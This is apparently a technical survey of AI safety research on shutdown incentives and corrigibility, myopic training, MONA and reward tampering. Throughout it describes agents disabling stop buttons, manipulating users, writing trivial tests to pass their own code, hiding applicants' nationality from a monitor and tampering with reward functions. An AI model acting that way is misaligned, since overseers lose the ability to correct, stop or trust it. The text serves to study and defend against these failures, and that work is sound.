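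| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm got both right, because each one either allows for changes to its later actions or ignores them, whatever causes them.

These results are clearer for some algorithms than for others. Each result shows only which way the trained policy was more likely to move at its first real choice. In the Off-Switch runs, Virtual Sarsa's average probability of disabling the switch rose near the end of training, and individual runs went back and forth between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt think this was probably caused by the fixed learning rate, which they used because the usual shrinking rate made learning in this environment extremely slow.

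A designer can get both behaviours from Q-learning by crediting the action the agent chose when whisky changes its action, and the action the environment executed when the off switch changes it. But this works only for effects the designer has foreseen. If a robot unexpectedly damages its own motor, and the code treats the resulting wrong movements as overrides, the robot won't learn to avoid the damage.

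### Making shutdown cost nothing

An outer loop that copies the highest-scoring agents can undo any of these fixes to the update rule, because agents that leave the button alone still average 5, while those that disable it get 9. Changing the objective, by contrast, changes the scores that the loop uses to select agents.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare several such objectives in one diagram, which they call a *shutdown problem*. It contains the path

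D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

D₁ is an early decision that may affect whether a person asks the agent to stop. H is the request, with H = 0 meaning "shut down". D₂ is the agent's response, S is whether the agent and any agents it has created have shut down, and U is the person's utility. D₂ and S are separate because an agent may be unable to shut down everything it has started, or a person may shut the agent down whatever it decides.

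*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Nate Soares and colleagues developed in 2015, pays the agent for what it loses through shutdown. Let R^N be the normal reward and R^S the reward when the request comes. The agent then also receives the compensation

f = E[R^N | H = 1] − E[R^S | H = 0].

Its expected total is

P(H = 1) E[R^N | H = 1] + P(H = 0)(E[R^S | H = 0] + f) = E[R^N | H = 1].

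The expected score no longer depends on the probability of a request, so the agent gains nothing by changing that probability. In the button example, the compensation is 10, so leaving the button alone scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 on average, while disabling it scores 9. Even selection by total score therefore favours leaving the button alone.

The compensation for shutdown has to be accurate. If the task turns out to be worth 14 but the compensation is still 10, leaving the button alone is worth 12 and disabling it is worth 13, so the agent disables it. If the developers instead give 14 on shutdown for a task worth 10, an agent that can press its own button without a penalty will do so. This is why f has to be calculated from the reward the agent would actually have received, and so varies with the agent's early decisions.

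The other approach is to calculate the agent's score as if its early decision could not affect the request. Carey and Everitt call this *causal indifference* and credit it to Jessica Taylor's 2016 work. It is a special case of a path-specific objective. Suppose we hold the probability of shutdown at its default of 0.5, whether or not the agent disables the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 5, as before, and disabling it is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Developers can't measure this score directly from real episodes, because an agent that has disabled its button never gets shut down. They need a model, or some other way to score the agent as if it had been shut down half the time.

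Koen Holtman's *counterfactual planning*, from 2021, builds this kind of change into the agent's planning with two diagrams. The learning diagram represents the real world, from which the agent learns to predict the effects of its actions. The planning diagram represents an altered world. The agent looks for the best action in that world and then carries it out in the real one. For example, people may be able to change the agent's reward function through an input terminal. In the planning diagram, the present reward function can stay in force whatever they enter, so the agent plans as if it had nothing to gain from manipulating them. The learning diagram still contains the real terminal, so the agent's predictions needn't become less accurate. If we apply the same idea to the button, the agent plans for a world where nobody presses it, and leaving the button alone is worth 10 while disabling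 it is worth 9.

### When breaking the button is a by-product

In all these calculations, the agent leaves the button alone because it would lose 1 by disabling it. Suppose the agent would instead gain 0.1 by disabling it, perhaps because the shortest route runs over the button's cable.

| Training design | Leave the button | Disable at a cost of 1 | Disable with a gain of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
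| Ordinary reward | 5 | 9 | 10.1 |
| Q-learning, press recorded as an override | 10 | 9 | 10.1 |
| Compensation of 10 on shutdown | 10 | 9 | 10.1 |
| Shutdown held at its default distribution | 5 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Planning as if nobody presses | 10 | 9 | 10.1 |

Every agent in the last column disables the button, so an overseer can't use it to stop any of them. The four redesigned agents have objectives or estimates that give them no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the request. They disable the button as a side effect, not to avoid shutdown, so this case falls under the impact incentive.

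Soares and colleagues wanted more than indifference. They called an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it creates. An agent that drives over the cable for 0.1 fails the repair and preservation conditions, because removing its incentive to resist shutdown did not give it an incentive to keep shutdown possible.

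Causal indifference can work better than the table suggests, depending on where the damage occurs. The calculations in the table hold the whole shutdown event fixed. Carey and Everitt hold only the *request* fixed and subtract a penalty k if a request comes and the agent doesn't shut down. With equal weight on the two possible requests, cutting the wire between the button and the agent's power supply is worth 5.1 − 0.5k, compared with 5 for leaving it, so the agent leaves the wire intact if k is above 0.2.

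The same penalty discourages the agent from creating helpers that nobody can stop. Suppose such a helper would raise the task reward from 10 to 11. A utility-indifferent agent makes its early decision as if no request will come, so it creates the helper to get the higher reward. The causally indifferent agent also has to score well when the request does come, and it can't do that if it has created a helper that can't be stopped.

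Nothing in this objective protects the causes of the request. The calculation sets the request to each value directly, so the agent's score doesn't depend on whether the overseer can see what is happening. For example, the agent would cut the cable to the overseer's camera if the cable lay on its shortest route.

### What a controllable agent has to do

Carey and Everitt therefore define control by what the agent does and what follows from it, without referring to its incentives. They call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

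- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, so a request to shut down always results in shutdown.
- *Vigilance*: the policy ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing would be worse for them than stopping.
- *Caution*: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so shutting the agent down does no harm on average, compared with a neutral level of 0.

The third condition is needed because a perfectly obedient agent could make itself the only operator of a hospital's power supply, and then even a vigilant person would never dare to switch it off.

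Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is expected to be at least as good. The person's expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the agent had always shut down, and under the caution condition that utility is at least 0.

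A weaker property requires obedience only to requests that actually occur. Carey and Everitt call a policy with this property *weakly shutdown instructable*. A chatbot that would ignore a stop request could still qualify by treating its users so well that none of them ever had reason to make one. The property therefore gives no protection if a user makes an unexpected request.

Another related condition, *shutdown alignment*, requires the agent to shut down whenever a vigilant person would have to ask it to, whether or not anyone does. Suppose half of a chatbot's users gain 1 from a longer conversation and the other half lose 1. A chatbot that lets users decide for themselves and obeys them yields 0.5 on average. A second chatbot manipulates its users into asking for the opposite of what is good for them, then does the opposite of what they ask. It stops in exactly the right cases, so it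 is shutdown aligned and also yields 0.5. But if its users come to care only about being obeyed, the second chatbot gives them −1, while shutting down would have given them 0.

This test is *non-obstruction*, a concept from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. It checks whether people who change their minds still do at least as well as they would under shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it passes for every change of mind that leaves the person's vigilance intact. The policy doesn't have to be cautious, so even the agent that runs the hospital's power supply could pass.

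The indifference methods meet these standards only under strong assumptions. Utility indifference gives weak shutdown instructability and causal indifference gives the full version, but both proofs assume that an agent indifferent to the shutdown request will leave the person vigilant. That assumption fails in the example of the cut camera cable.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that instead maximises the task reward subject to the three conditions, and it is correct whenever some policy satisfies them all. But two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, refer to the person's true utility, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a developer who could write that down would have much less need for a stop button. They suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans, or penalising effects that are large or hard to reverse. The theorem requires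 vigilance to hold with certainty, and none of these approximations guarantees that.

### Giving the agent a reason to keep the button

An agent would protect the button if the button were useful to it. In the *off-switch game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is, so it can learn from a press. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that finishing is worth 10 to the overseer and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. The expected value of going ahead regardless is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the overseer always knows which case it is and presses the button only in the bad one, the expected value of leaving the button on is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent would now give up the extra 0.1 to keep the button.

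That result depends on the overseer's judgement. If the overseer makes the right call only 80% of the time in either case, leaving the button on is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8, less than the 7 for going ahead, so the agent disables it. An agent with too much confidence in the task would also disable it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights another condition, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already raised. If the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the button first, then learn the answer and decide for itself. In the example, free information from another source would make disabling the button worth 9.1 and keeping it worth 9.

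Recent work looks for objectives that don't depend on the agent already caring about a person's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts from a gridworld much like Off-Switch and shows how simple fixes fail. If developers forbid the agent from refusing a shutdown request, it takes a detour to the button that blocks requests. If they reward it for accepting requests, it goes back and forth to trigger more requests.

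Hudson's construction first lets the agent refuse any request at no cost. Refusing is then the cheapest way to avoid shutdown, so there is no point in paying to block the request. The next step uses the return that each action would bring under the original goal *if the agent refused*, written Q(s, a₀). The agent receives this predicted value as its reward even if it accepts, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

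R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a₀) + δ · 1[i = 1],

where i = 1 means "accept" and i = 0 means "refuse". The agent maximises only this immediate reward, so it has no later reward to protect. In the button example, leaving the button and accepting requests is worth 10 + δ, leaving it and refusing is worth 10, and disabling it is worth at most 9 + δ. The agent leaves the button alone and accepts.

Hudson proves that, under mild conditions, the new agent performs as well as the original up to the first request. The method applies to almost any goal and doesn't require the agent to care about a person's utility. It does need a good prediction of what would happen if the agent refused. An agent that always accepts never produces evidence about this, so the prediction has to come from a model or from episodes in which refusals take effect.

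The by-product problem remains. If disabling the button brings a gain of 0.1, disabling and accepting is worth 10.1 + δ, which is more than 10 + δ. Hudson's definition counts this agent as corrigible because the only test is whether the agent would act differently if requests could no longer change its goal, and this agent would drive over the cable in either case. Hudson concedes in a footnote that the method doesn't strictly discourage an agent from blocking requests when it loses nothing by doing so, and advises developers to make disruption at least slightly disadvantageous. That is sensible advice for a known button, but Hudson also points out that designers can't list every way an agent might block a request.

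The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead gives the agent incomplete preferences. It prefers one course of events to another only if both last equally long, so it never gives anything up to last longer. Among full-length outcomes, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. But that comparison reverses too if disabling the button brings a gain of 0.1 instead of a loss of 1. Hudson also objects that the method can reduce performance and that it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

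Indifference may not be the right aim. Thornley asks for an agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe arguably ought to encourage people to stop it. An indifferent agent has no reason to do so, for the same reason that it has none to spare the camera cable. The paper also limits the requirement to specified circumstances.

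*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that the difficulty lies in using a single reward. It presents a proof that no single reward function, summed over time with discounting, can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' corrigibility criteria across a broad class of environments. A single reward can still work in one environment. In the button example, a penalty of 1 for a broken button outweighs a gain of 0.1, but it would not outweigh a gain of 2 in another environment.

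The proposed alternative keeps several rewards separate and ranks them. The agent first satisfies the safety rewards and uses the task reward only to choose among the actions that remain. If keeping the button working ranks above the task, no gain on the task can justify breaking it. This addresses the by-product problem directly, but a strict ranking makes the agent too cautious about small risks. If a useful route carried a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the button and a nearly useless one carried none, the agent would take the nearly useless one. Designers could tell it to treat such small risks as zero, but then they would have to decide how much risk to the button to accept for the sake of the task.

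## Does limiting how far ahead training assigns credit remove incentives?

In the stop-button example, disabling the button costs 1 immediately and protects a reward of 10 that comes later. If the update rule credited each action only with the reward from its own step, disabling the button would score −1 and leaving it alone would score 0, so the agent would learn to leave it alone. This is *myopic training*. In MDP notation, it sets the discount factor γ to 0, and the agent learns

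π(s) = arg max_a R(s, a).

Myopic training removes the agent's incentive to arrange its own future rewards, as long as nothing else in the training setup selects for doing so. It also removes the credit that teaches an agent to plan, so developers who want a capable agent have to supply foresight another way.

### The path that myopic training cuts

Suppose an action A_t affects its own reward, R_t, and also the next state, which affects the next reward:

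A_t → R_t and A_t → S_{t+1} → R_{t+1}.

Ordinary reinforcement learning counts both R_t and R_{t+1} when it updates the choice of A_t, so both are utility nodes and the diagram admits an ICI on S_{t+1}. Myopic training counts only R_t. The action still affects S_{t+1} and R_{t+1}, so those arrows remain, but R_{t+1} is no longer a utility node for this decision. The diagram has no path from A_t through S_{t+1} to utility, so it admits no ICI on S_{t+1} or anything after it.

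Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that change the distribution of their own inputs. Such a change can be useful, as when an effective collision alarm makes its own warnings false because drivers brake in time. The concern is that a system might improve its score by changing its inputs in ways its designers didn't intend.

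Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn that behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. Myopic training hides the incentive to influence later states. Given the reward and the environment, that influence would still improve the score, so another change to the learning procedure can reveal the incentive.

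### How copying the best learners restores it

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous action. The agent can't observe that action, and its reward is as follows:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises reward by 0.5 now and lowers it by 1 on the next step. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. A myopic agent should defect, so defecting passes this test and cooperating fails it. Cooperation means that training has favoured giving up reward now to improve the next state.

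Agents that learned by REINFORCE with γ = 0 almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst fifth's parameters and settings with those of the best fifth, then randomly alters the settings, such as the learning rate. The loop ranked learners only by their reward on the last step of each interval. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate.

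The two diagrams show where the incentive comes from. Without the outer loop, the decision is a single action, and the only utility is that step's reward:

A_t → R_t.

The outer loop chooses between whole policies, so its decision is Π and its utility is the reward on the last step:

Π → A_{T−1} → S_T → R_T.

Both cases use the same reward table and inner update rule. The path across steps appears because a single policy chooses both the action the loop scores and the earlier action that set the state.

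The outer loop revealed the incentive even with T = 1, when it ranked learners after every step. A learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so its reward tends to come from the better row of the table. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, five learners always cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector scores 0.5, and the loop copies it over another learner, which also scores 0.5 the first time it defects. If we continue the example, both defectors then score −0.5 while the cooperators score 0, and the loop gradually replaces the defectors with cooperators.

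There seem to be two ways for the incentive to return, and Krueger and colleagues ran a control experiment for each. One experiment used REINFORCE as the outer loop to maximise total reward over the last T steps. Its agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1, which fits the explanation that the outer loop was optimising over a longer period.

The other control used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop, and took a random action 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. This happened because the agent usually repeats its last action, so most of its defections follow defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. The estimated values of the two actions can then stay nearly equal, at about −0.07 each in the runs where it learned to cooperate, even though defecting would earn more on any given step. If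 the agent could observe its previous action, it could compare cooperating and defecting after the same previous action, and would find that defecting earns more in either case.

The Q-learning failure occurred only when Krueger and colleagues gave the agent a made-up memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5 and set the first state to "cooperated". Without this unusual start, every agent learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't show that Q-learning often fails in this way.

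The outer loop had the same effect on supervised learning. In a second test, a system predicts two random numbers at each step, both with a mean of 0. The second number has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², but it is exactly 0 if the system's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5. Predicting 0 for both gives the lowest expected error on each step. Raising the second prediction to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current step's expected squared error and removes σ² from the next step's. Ordinary gradient descent did not learn to raise the prediction, but population-based training with a large population often did.

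### A recommender that changes its audience

These tests are deliberately tiny, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the recommender is given a user's type, puts one article at the top and is trained on the user's click. The top article increases that type's interest in its topic. Users of that type also return more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise this score either by learning what users like or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

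Krueger and colleagues trained groups of 20 recommenders, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. They repeated the comparison 20 times. With the loop, accuracy rose faster, the audience changed faster, and its interests changed both faster and more overall. The audience typically narrowed to a single user type within a few hundred steps.

Since the copied recommenders were also more accurate, the larger changes might have been a by-product of better predictions. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Below about 60%, those from the outer loop changed their users less than the others did, and above 60% they changed them more. This suggests that the loop favoured influence on users only among fairly accurate recommenders. The finding held only when the simulation's starting audience was roughly even and the mix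 of users changed faster than their interests. The experiment also can't measure how strongly articles change real users, since the designers wrote that effect into the simulation.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* to hide the incentive again. It runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If N is larger than the interval T, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop next ranks the population. When a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive benefits from the better state, so the path from a policy through the next state now leads to another learner's score. Because the loop ranks learners against one another, helping the next one is a disadvantage.

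In both small tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level seen without an outer loop. It also made all the Q-learning agents defect. The main exception was population-based training with only ten learners and T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the recommender simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on how much the outer loop changed users, and it made learning harder when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies diverging, so that the best recommendations for one audience were no longer the best for another. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence one another, which would be hard to arrange for a real service whose users talk to each other.

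### Foresight from an overseer

In *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA), an overseer judges each action's future usefulness, and the agent receives that judgement as part of its immediate reward. This supplies the foresight that a purely myopic agent lacks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed MONA to counter *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. They call a hack *multi-step* if at least two of its steps are necessary for the high return and none of them is sufficient alone.

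The agent learns the policy

π(s) = arg max_a [r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)],

where r^I is the ordinary reward for the step and r^A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. To implement this with a policy-gradient method, the training code splits each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs the usual update.

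Farquhar and colleagues compare the causal influence diagrams for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. In MONA's diagram, an action affects the next state, which affects that step's reward and approval. By the path criterion, the diagram admits an ICI on these three variables but not on any later state or reward. The diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning also admits an ICI on every later state and reward.

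The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action, for example by making a bad plan sound good. Under MONA, the overseer has to judge one step at a time instead of catching a multi-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be easier if each step is small enough. An outer loop that kept the MONA agents with the highest total reward would also restore the path through the whole policy.

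### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

In the two language-model tests, Farquhar and colleagues gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. This comparison is half of the two-way test for the source of an incentive. Both tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode.

In one experiment, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another language model grades the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the code depends on passing the model's own tests, with a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning produced trivial tests. For a sorting problem, the model tested an already sorted list ten times and submitted code that returned its input unchanged.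 The model trained with MONA received less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. So a close counterpart of the unwanted incentive in the earlier test-editing example appeared in a trained model, and cutting credit between steps removed it. The prompt told the model to be a "bad programmer", because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it. Farquhar and colleagues think this affected what the model explored.

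The other test uses invented loan applications. The model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the application after seeing only the summary. The correct answer matches nationality every time but matches the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

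The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above that limit, while a monitor that checked the summaries for nationality found almost nothing. The model had learned to describe English applicants, whom it had to reject to score highly, more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh ones. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, this model's reward fell sharply. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its reward.

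The monitor's penalty seems to have contributed little to this result. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and ordinary reinforcement learning still produced hidden references. The result in this test depended on whether the reward for the loan decision counted towards the summary.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives exact rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for agents trained with PPO:

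| | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

To rule out poor exploration as the cause, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack. In the programming test, too, models trained with either method tried multi-step hacks, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced them.

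### What the overseer has to know, and what it costs

In Camera Dropbox, an agent that needs five more steps to push in a box can move closer or move away. Both choices give an immediate reward of −0.01, so without approval a myopic agent has no reason to prefer one. If it moves closer, four steps remain and the later return is 1 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.96. If it moves away, six remain and the later return is 0.94. The overseer's approval has to supply this difference of 0.02 at every step.

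Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. An overseer would know much less about a hard problem. They also added random errors to the approval, with a standard deviation as high as 0.9. Errors that large easily hide a difference of 0.02, and a fully myopic agent then did the task less reliably. Counting rewards several steps ahead helped, because the real reward of 1 then counted towards earlier actions, but a longer horizon also made camera-blocking more likely. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking, but a developer who didn't know how many steps a hack needed would have to guess which ones.

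A longer horizon can lower the total reward, and it doesn't always make an agent more dangerous. In one small decision problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to earn the maximum return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues couldn't prove that MONA rules out multi-step hacks. A myopic agent might take the first step of a hack because that step looks good in itself, then find the second step rewarding when it gets there. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such plans.

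Myopic training also doesn't guarantee that a model reasons myopically. Farquhar and colleagues cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo's 2020 argument that a model may learn to plan internally even if its training has a short horizon. A model might also have picked up a tendency to hack in earlier training. The diagram shows only that MONA gives no reward for carrying out such plans.

When the reward is faulty, as it was in all three tests, MONA is meant to make the agent earn less of it. When the reward is correct, however, MONA can stop the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues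 advised developers in January 2025 not to use MONA on the systems of the time, whose reward hacking people could still detect and correct.

A MONA agent can still outperform its overseer. Suppose the approval equals the return an expert would earn from the next state onwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. If the approval instead equals the return an optimal policy would earn from there, the agent's policy is optimal.

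### When approval brings the incentive back

That last result is a problem if the reward is faulty, because the optimal policy is then to hack the reward. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer who accurately predicted the highest total reward would approve of blocking the camera. The overseer's approval therefore has to reflect what they think is useful for the intended task, not just the reward they predict.

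The incentive can also return if the approval depends on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment. They gave each summary to a separate, frozen model, let that model make the decision and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. The diagram now contains the path

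summary → frozen model's decision → reward for the decision → approval,

so the agent again has a reason to influence the later decision, although it counts only its immediate approval.

Farquhar and colleagues list ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | How a multi-step hack could earn approval |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task | The overseer misjudges the action |
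| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The overseer misjudges the action |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Forecasters foresee that a hack will earn reward and don't say why |
| The overseer finishes the task and observes the reward | The agent steers the overseer into completing the hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The hack works in the simulator |
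| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | Any hack that ordinary reinforcement learning could learn |

An approval model that learns from outcomes can end up in the bottom row even if it is never given the outcome of the action it is judging. Suppose developers keep retraining it to predict the total reward in the current agent's episodes. Hacks that raise the total reward would then raise the model's predictions for the actions that led to them, and the agent would learn those actions. The approval model would be acting as the critic in an actor-critic pair, so developers would miss the incentive if they tested only the agent.

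Heath began to test learned approval in Camera Dropbox. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may only reflect the short training. The classifiers also learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise it.

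The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA as a way to address deception by language-model agents. These agents often take many steps, but Farquhar and colleagues' language-model tests had only two, and they ran longer episodes only in a small gridworld. In longer tasks, an overseer would have to judge many more steps without seeing how they turned out, and any shortcut that used those outcomes could restore the incentive.

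## Which training designs remove the incentive to tamper with the reward?

An agent that can change how its reward is computed may earn more by doing that than by doing its task, as when a coding agent edits its own tests. Myopic training, including MONA, can remove the incentive to tamper only if the tampering pays off on a later step. Several other designs remove the incentive entirely in theory, but each depends on assumptions about what the agent can affect, and researchers have tested few of these designs on trained systems.

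### What an agent can tamper with

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) starts with the *reward function*, the program that turns information about the world into a number. An agent could rewrite that program. If people train the program on their feedback, the agent could tamper with the *feedback*, for example by forging an update from its manufacturer. It could also falsify the program's *inputs*, as a self-driving car would if it exploited a GPS bug to appear to have arrived. Rewriting the program and tampering with the feedback are versions of one problem, because both change which reward function is used.

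Reward hacking is broader than reward tampering. An agent that finds a high-scoring state its designers overlooked has hacked the reward without touching the process that computes it. The designs below don't prevent this kind of hacking.

The paper's running example is a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step t, its reward is

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the area).

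The designers want diamonds, but by mistake Θ_diamond starts at −1 and Θ_rock at +1. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both. The agent can also flip either parameter by stepping on a particular tile. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds.

If Θ_t stands for the reward function in force at step t, the diagram has two paths from the first action to the next reward:

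A₁ → S₂ → R₂ and A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂.

The designers want the agent to use the path through the state S₂, but the path through Θ₂ means the diagram also admits an ICI on the reward function. Engineers could try to cut the arrow A₁ → Θ₂ by isolating or encrypting the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to stop a sufficiently capable agent. Their designs instead leave the arrow in place and change what the agent's score depends on.

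### Scoring the future with the present reward function

In *current-reward-function optimisation*, an agent acting at step k scores all later states with the reward function in force at step k. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for programs that can rewrite themselves. The agent's objective changes from the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) to the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). This removes the arrow from Θ₂ to the agent's score, and the agent can't alter Θ_k because it was already set when the agent chose its action. Grading the coding agent with a frozen copy of the original tests has the same effect.

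A longer path can remain. If the reward function changes, the agent will later act on the new one, and those later actions affect states that it now cares about:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

Time-inconsistency (TI) is the reversal of earlier plans when an agent's goal changes. Everitt and colleagues call an agent *TI-considering* if it takes into account that a different goal may govern its later actions. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its present goal will govern all of them, which removes the path from the influence diagram.

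To illustrate the difference, suppose the shortest route leads past the user, walking around the user takes one extra step, and flipping the diamond parameter takes two.

| First move | What the agent then does | Ordinary reward | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk past the user | Keeps a diamond in the area for 10 steps | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Walk round the user | Keeps a rock in the area for 9 steps | 9 | 9 | 9 |
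| Flip the diamond parameter | Keeps both in the area for 8 steps | 16 | 0 | 8 |

The ordinary agent tampers with the reward. The TI-considering agent predicts that it would fetch a diamond if the user corrected it, which its current reward function counts as −1 per step. It therefore avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The TI-ignoring agent expects to keep a rock in the area whatever happens, so it takes the shortest route, meets the user, who corrects it, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

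The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to resist or seek correction. It gets corrected only because the user is on its route. If the route past the user were longer, the agent would take the other route and never learn of the mistake. The TI-considering agent's one advantage is that it would also protect a *correct* reward function from accidents.

Both versions need two assumptions. The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Rewards must also depend only on states, not on which reward function is in force at the time. For the TI-considering agent, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might provoke a correction to learn something from the user's reaction.

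Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of Sarsa may naturally be TI-considering and that off-policy methods such as Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring. They infer this from the work on interruptions and modified actions, in which one variant, Virtual Sarsa, behaved like Q-learning, so the suggestion does not cover every form of Sarsa. The labels describe only how an algorithm treats changes in its later behaviour. Ordinary Q-learning still trains on the reward it receives, which comes from Θ_t, so in this gridworld it can learn to flip the parameter for a reward of 16. An engineer who wants the TI-ignoring agent must also score its experience with the present reward function. The paper's pseudo-code does this by predicting future states and scoring those predictions.

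### Learning a goal without steering it

A TI-ignoring agent can't plan for a correction that it expects, whereas an agent that does plan for one might try to influence it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Success as a banker earns a reward of 10, and success as a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can give itself the higher-reward goal by asking its mother.

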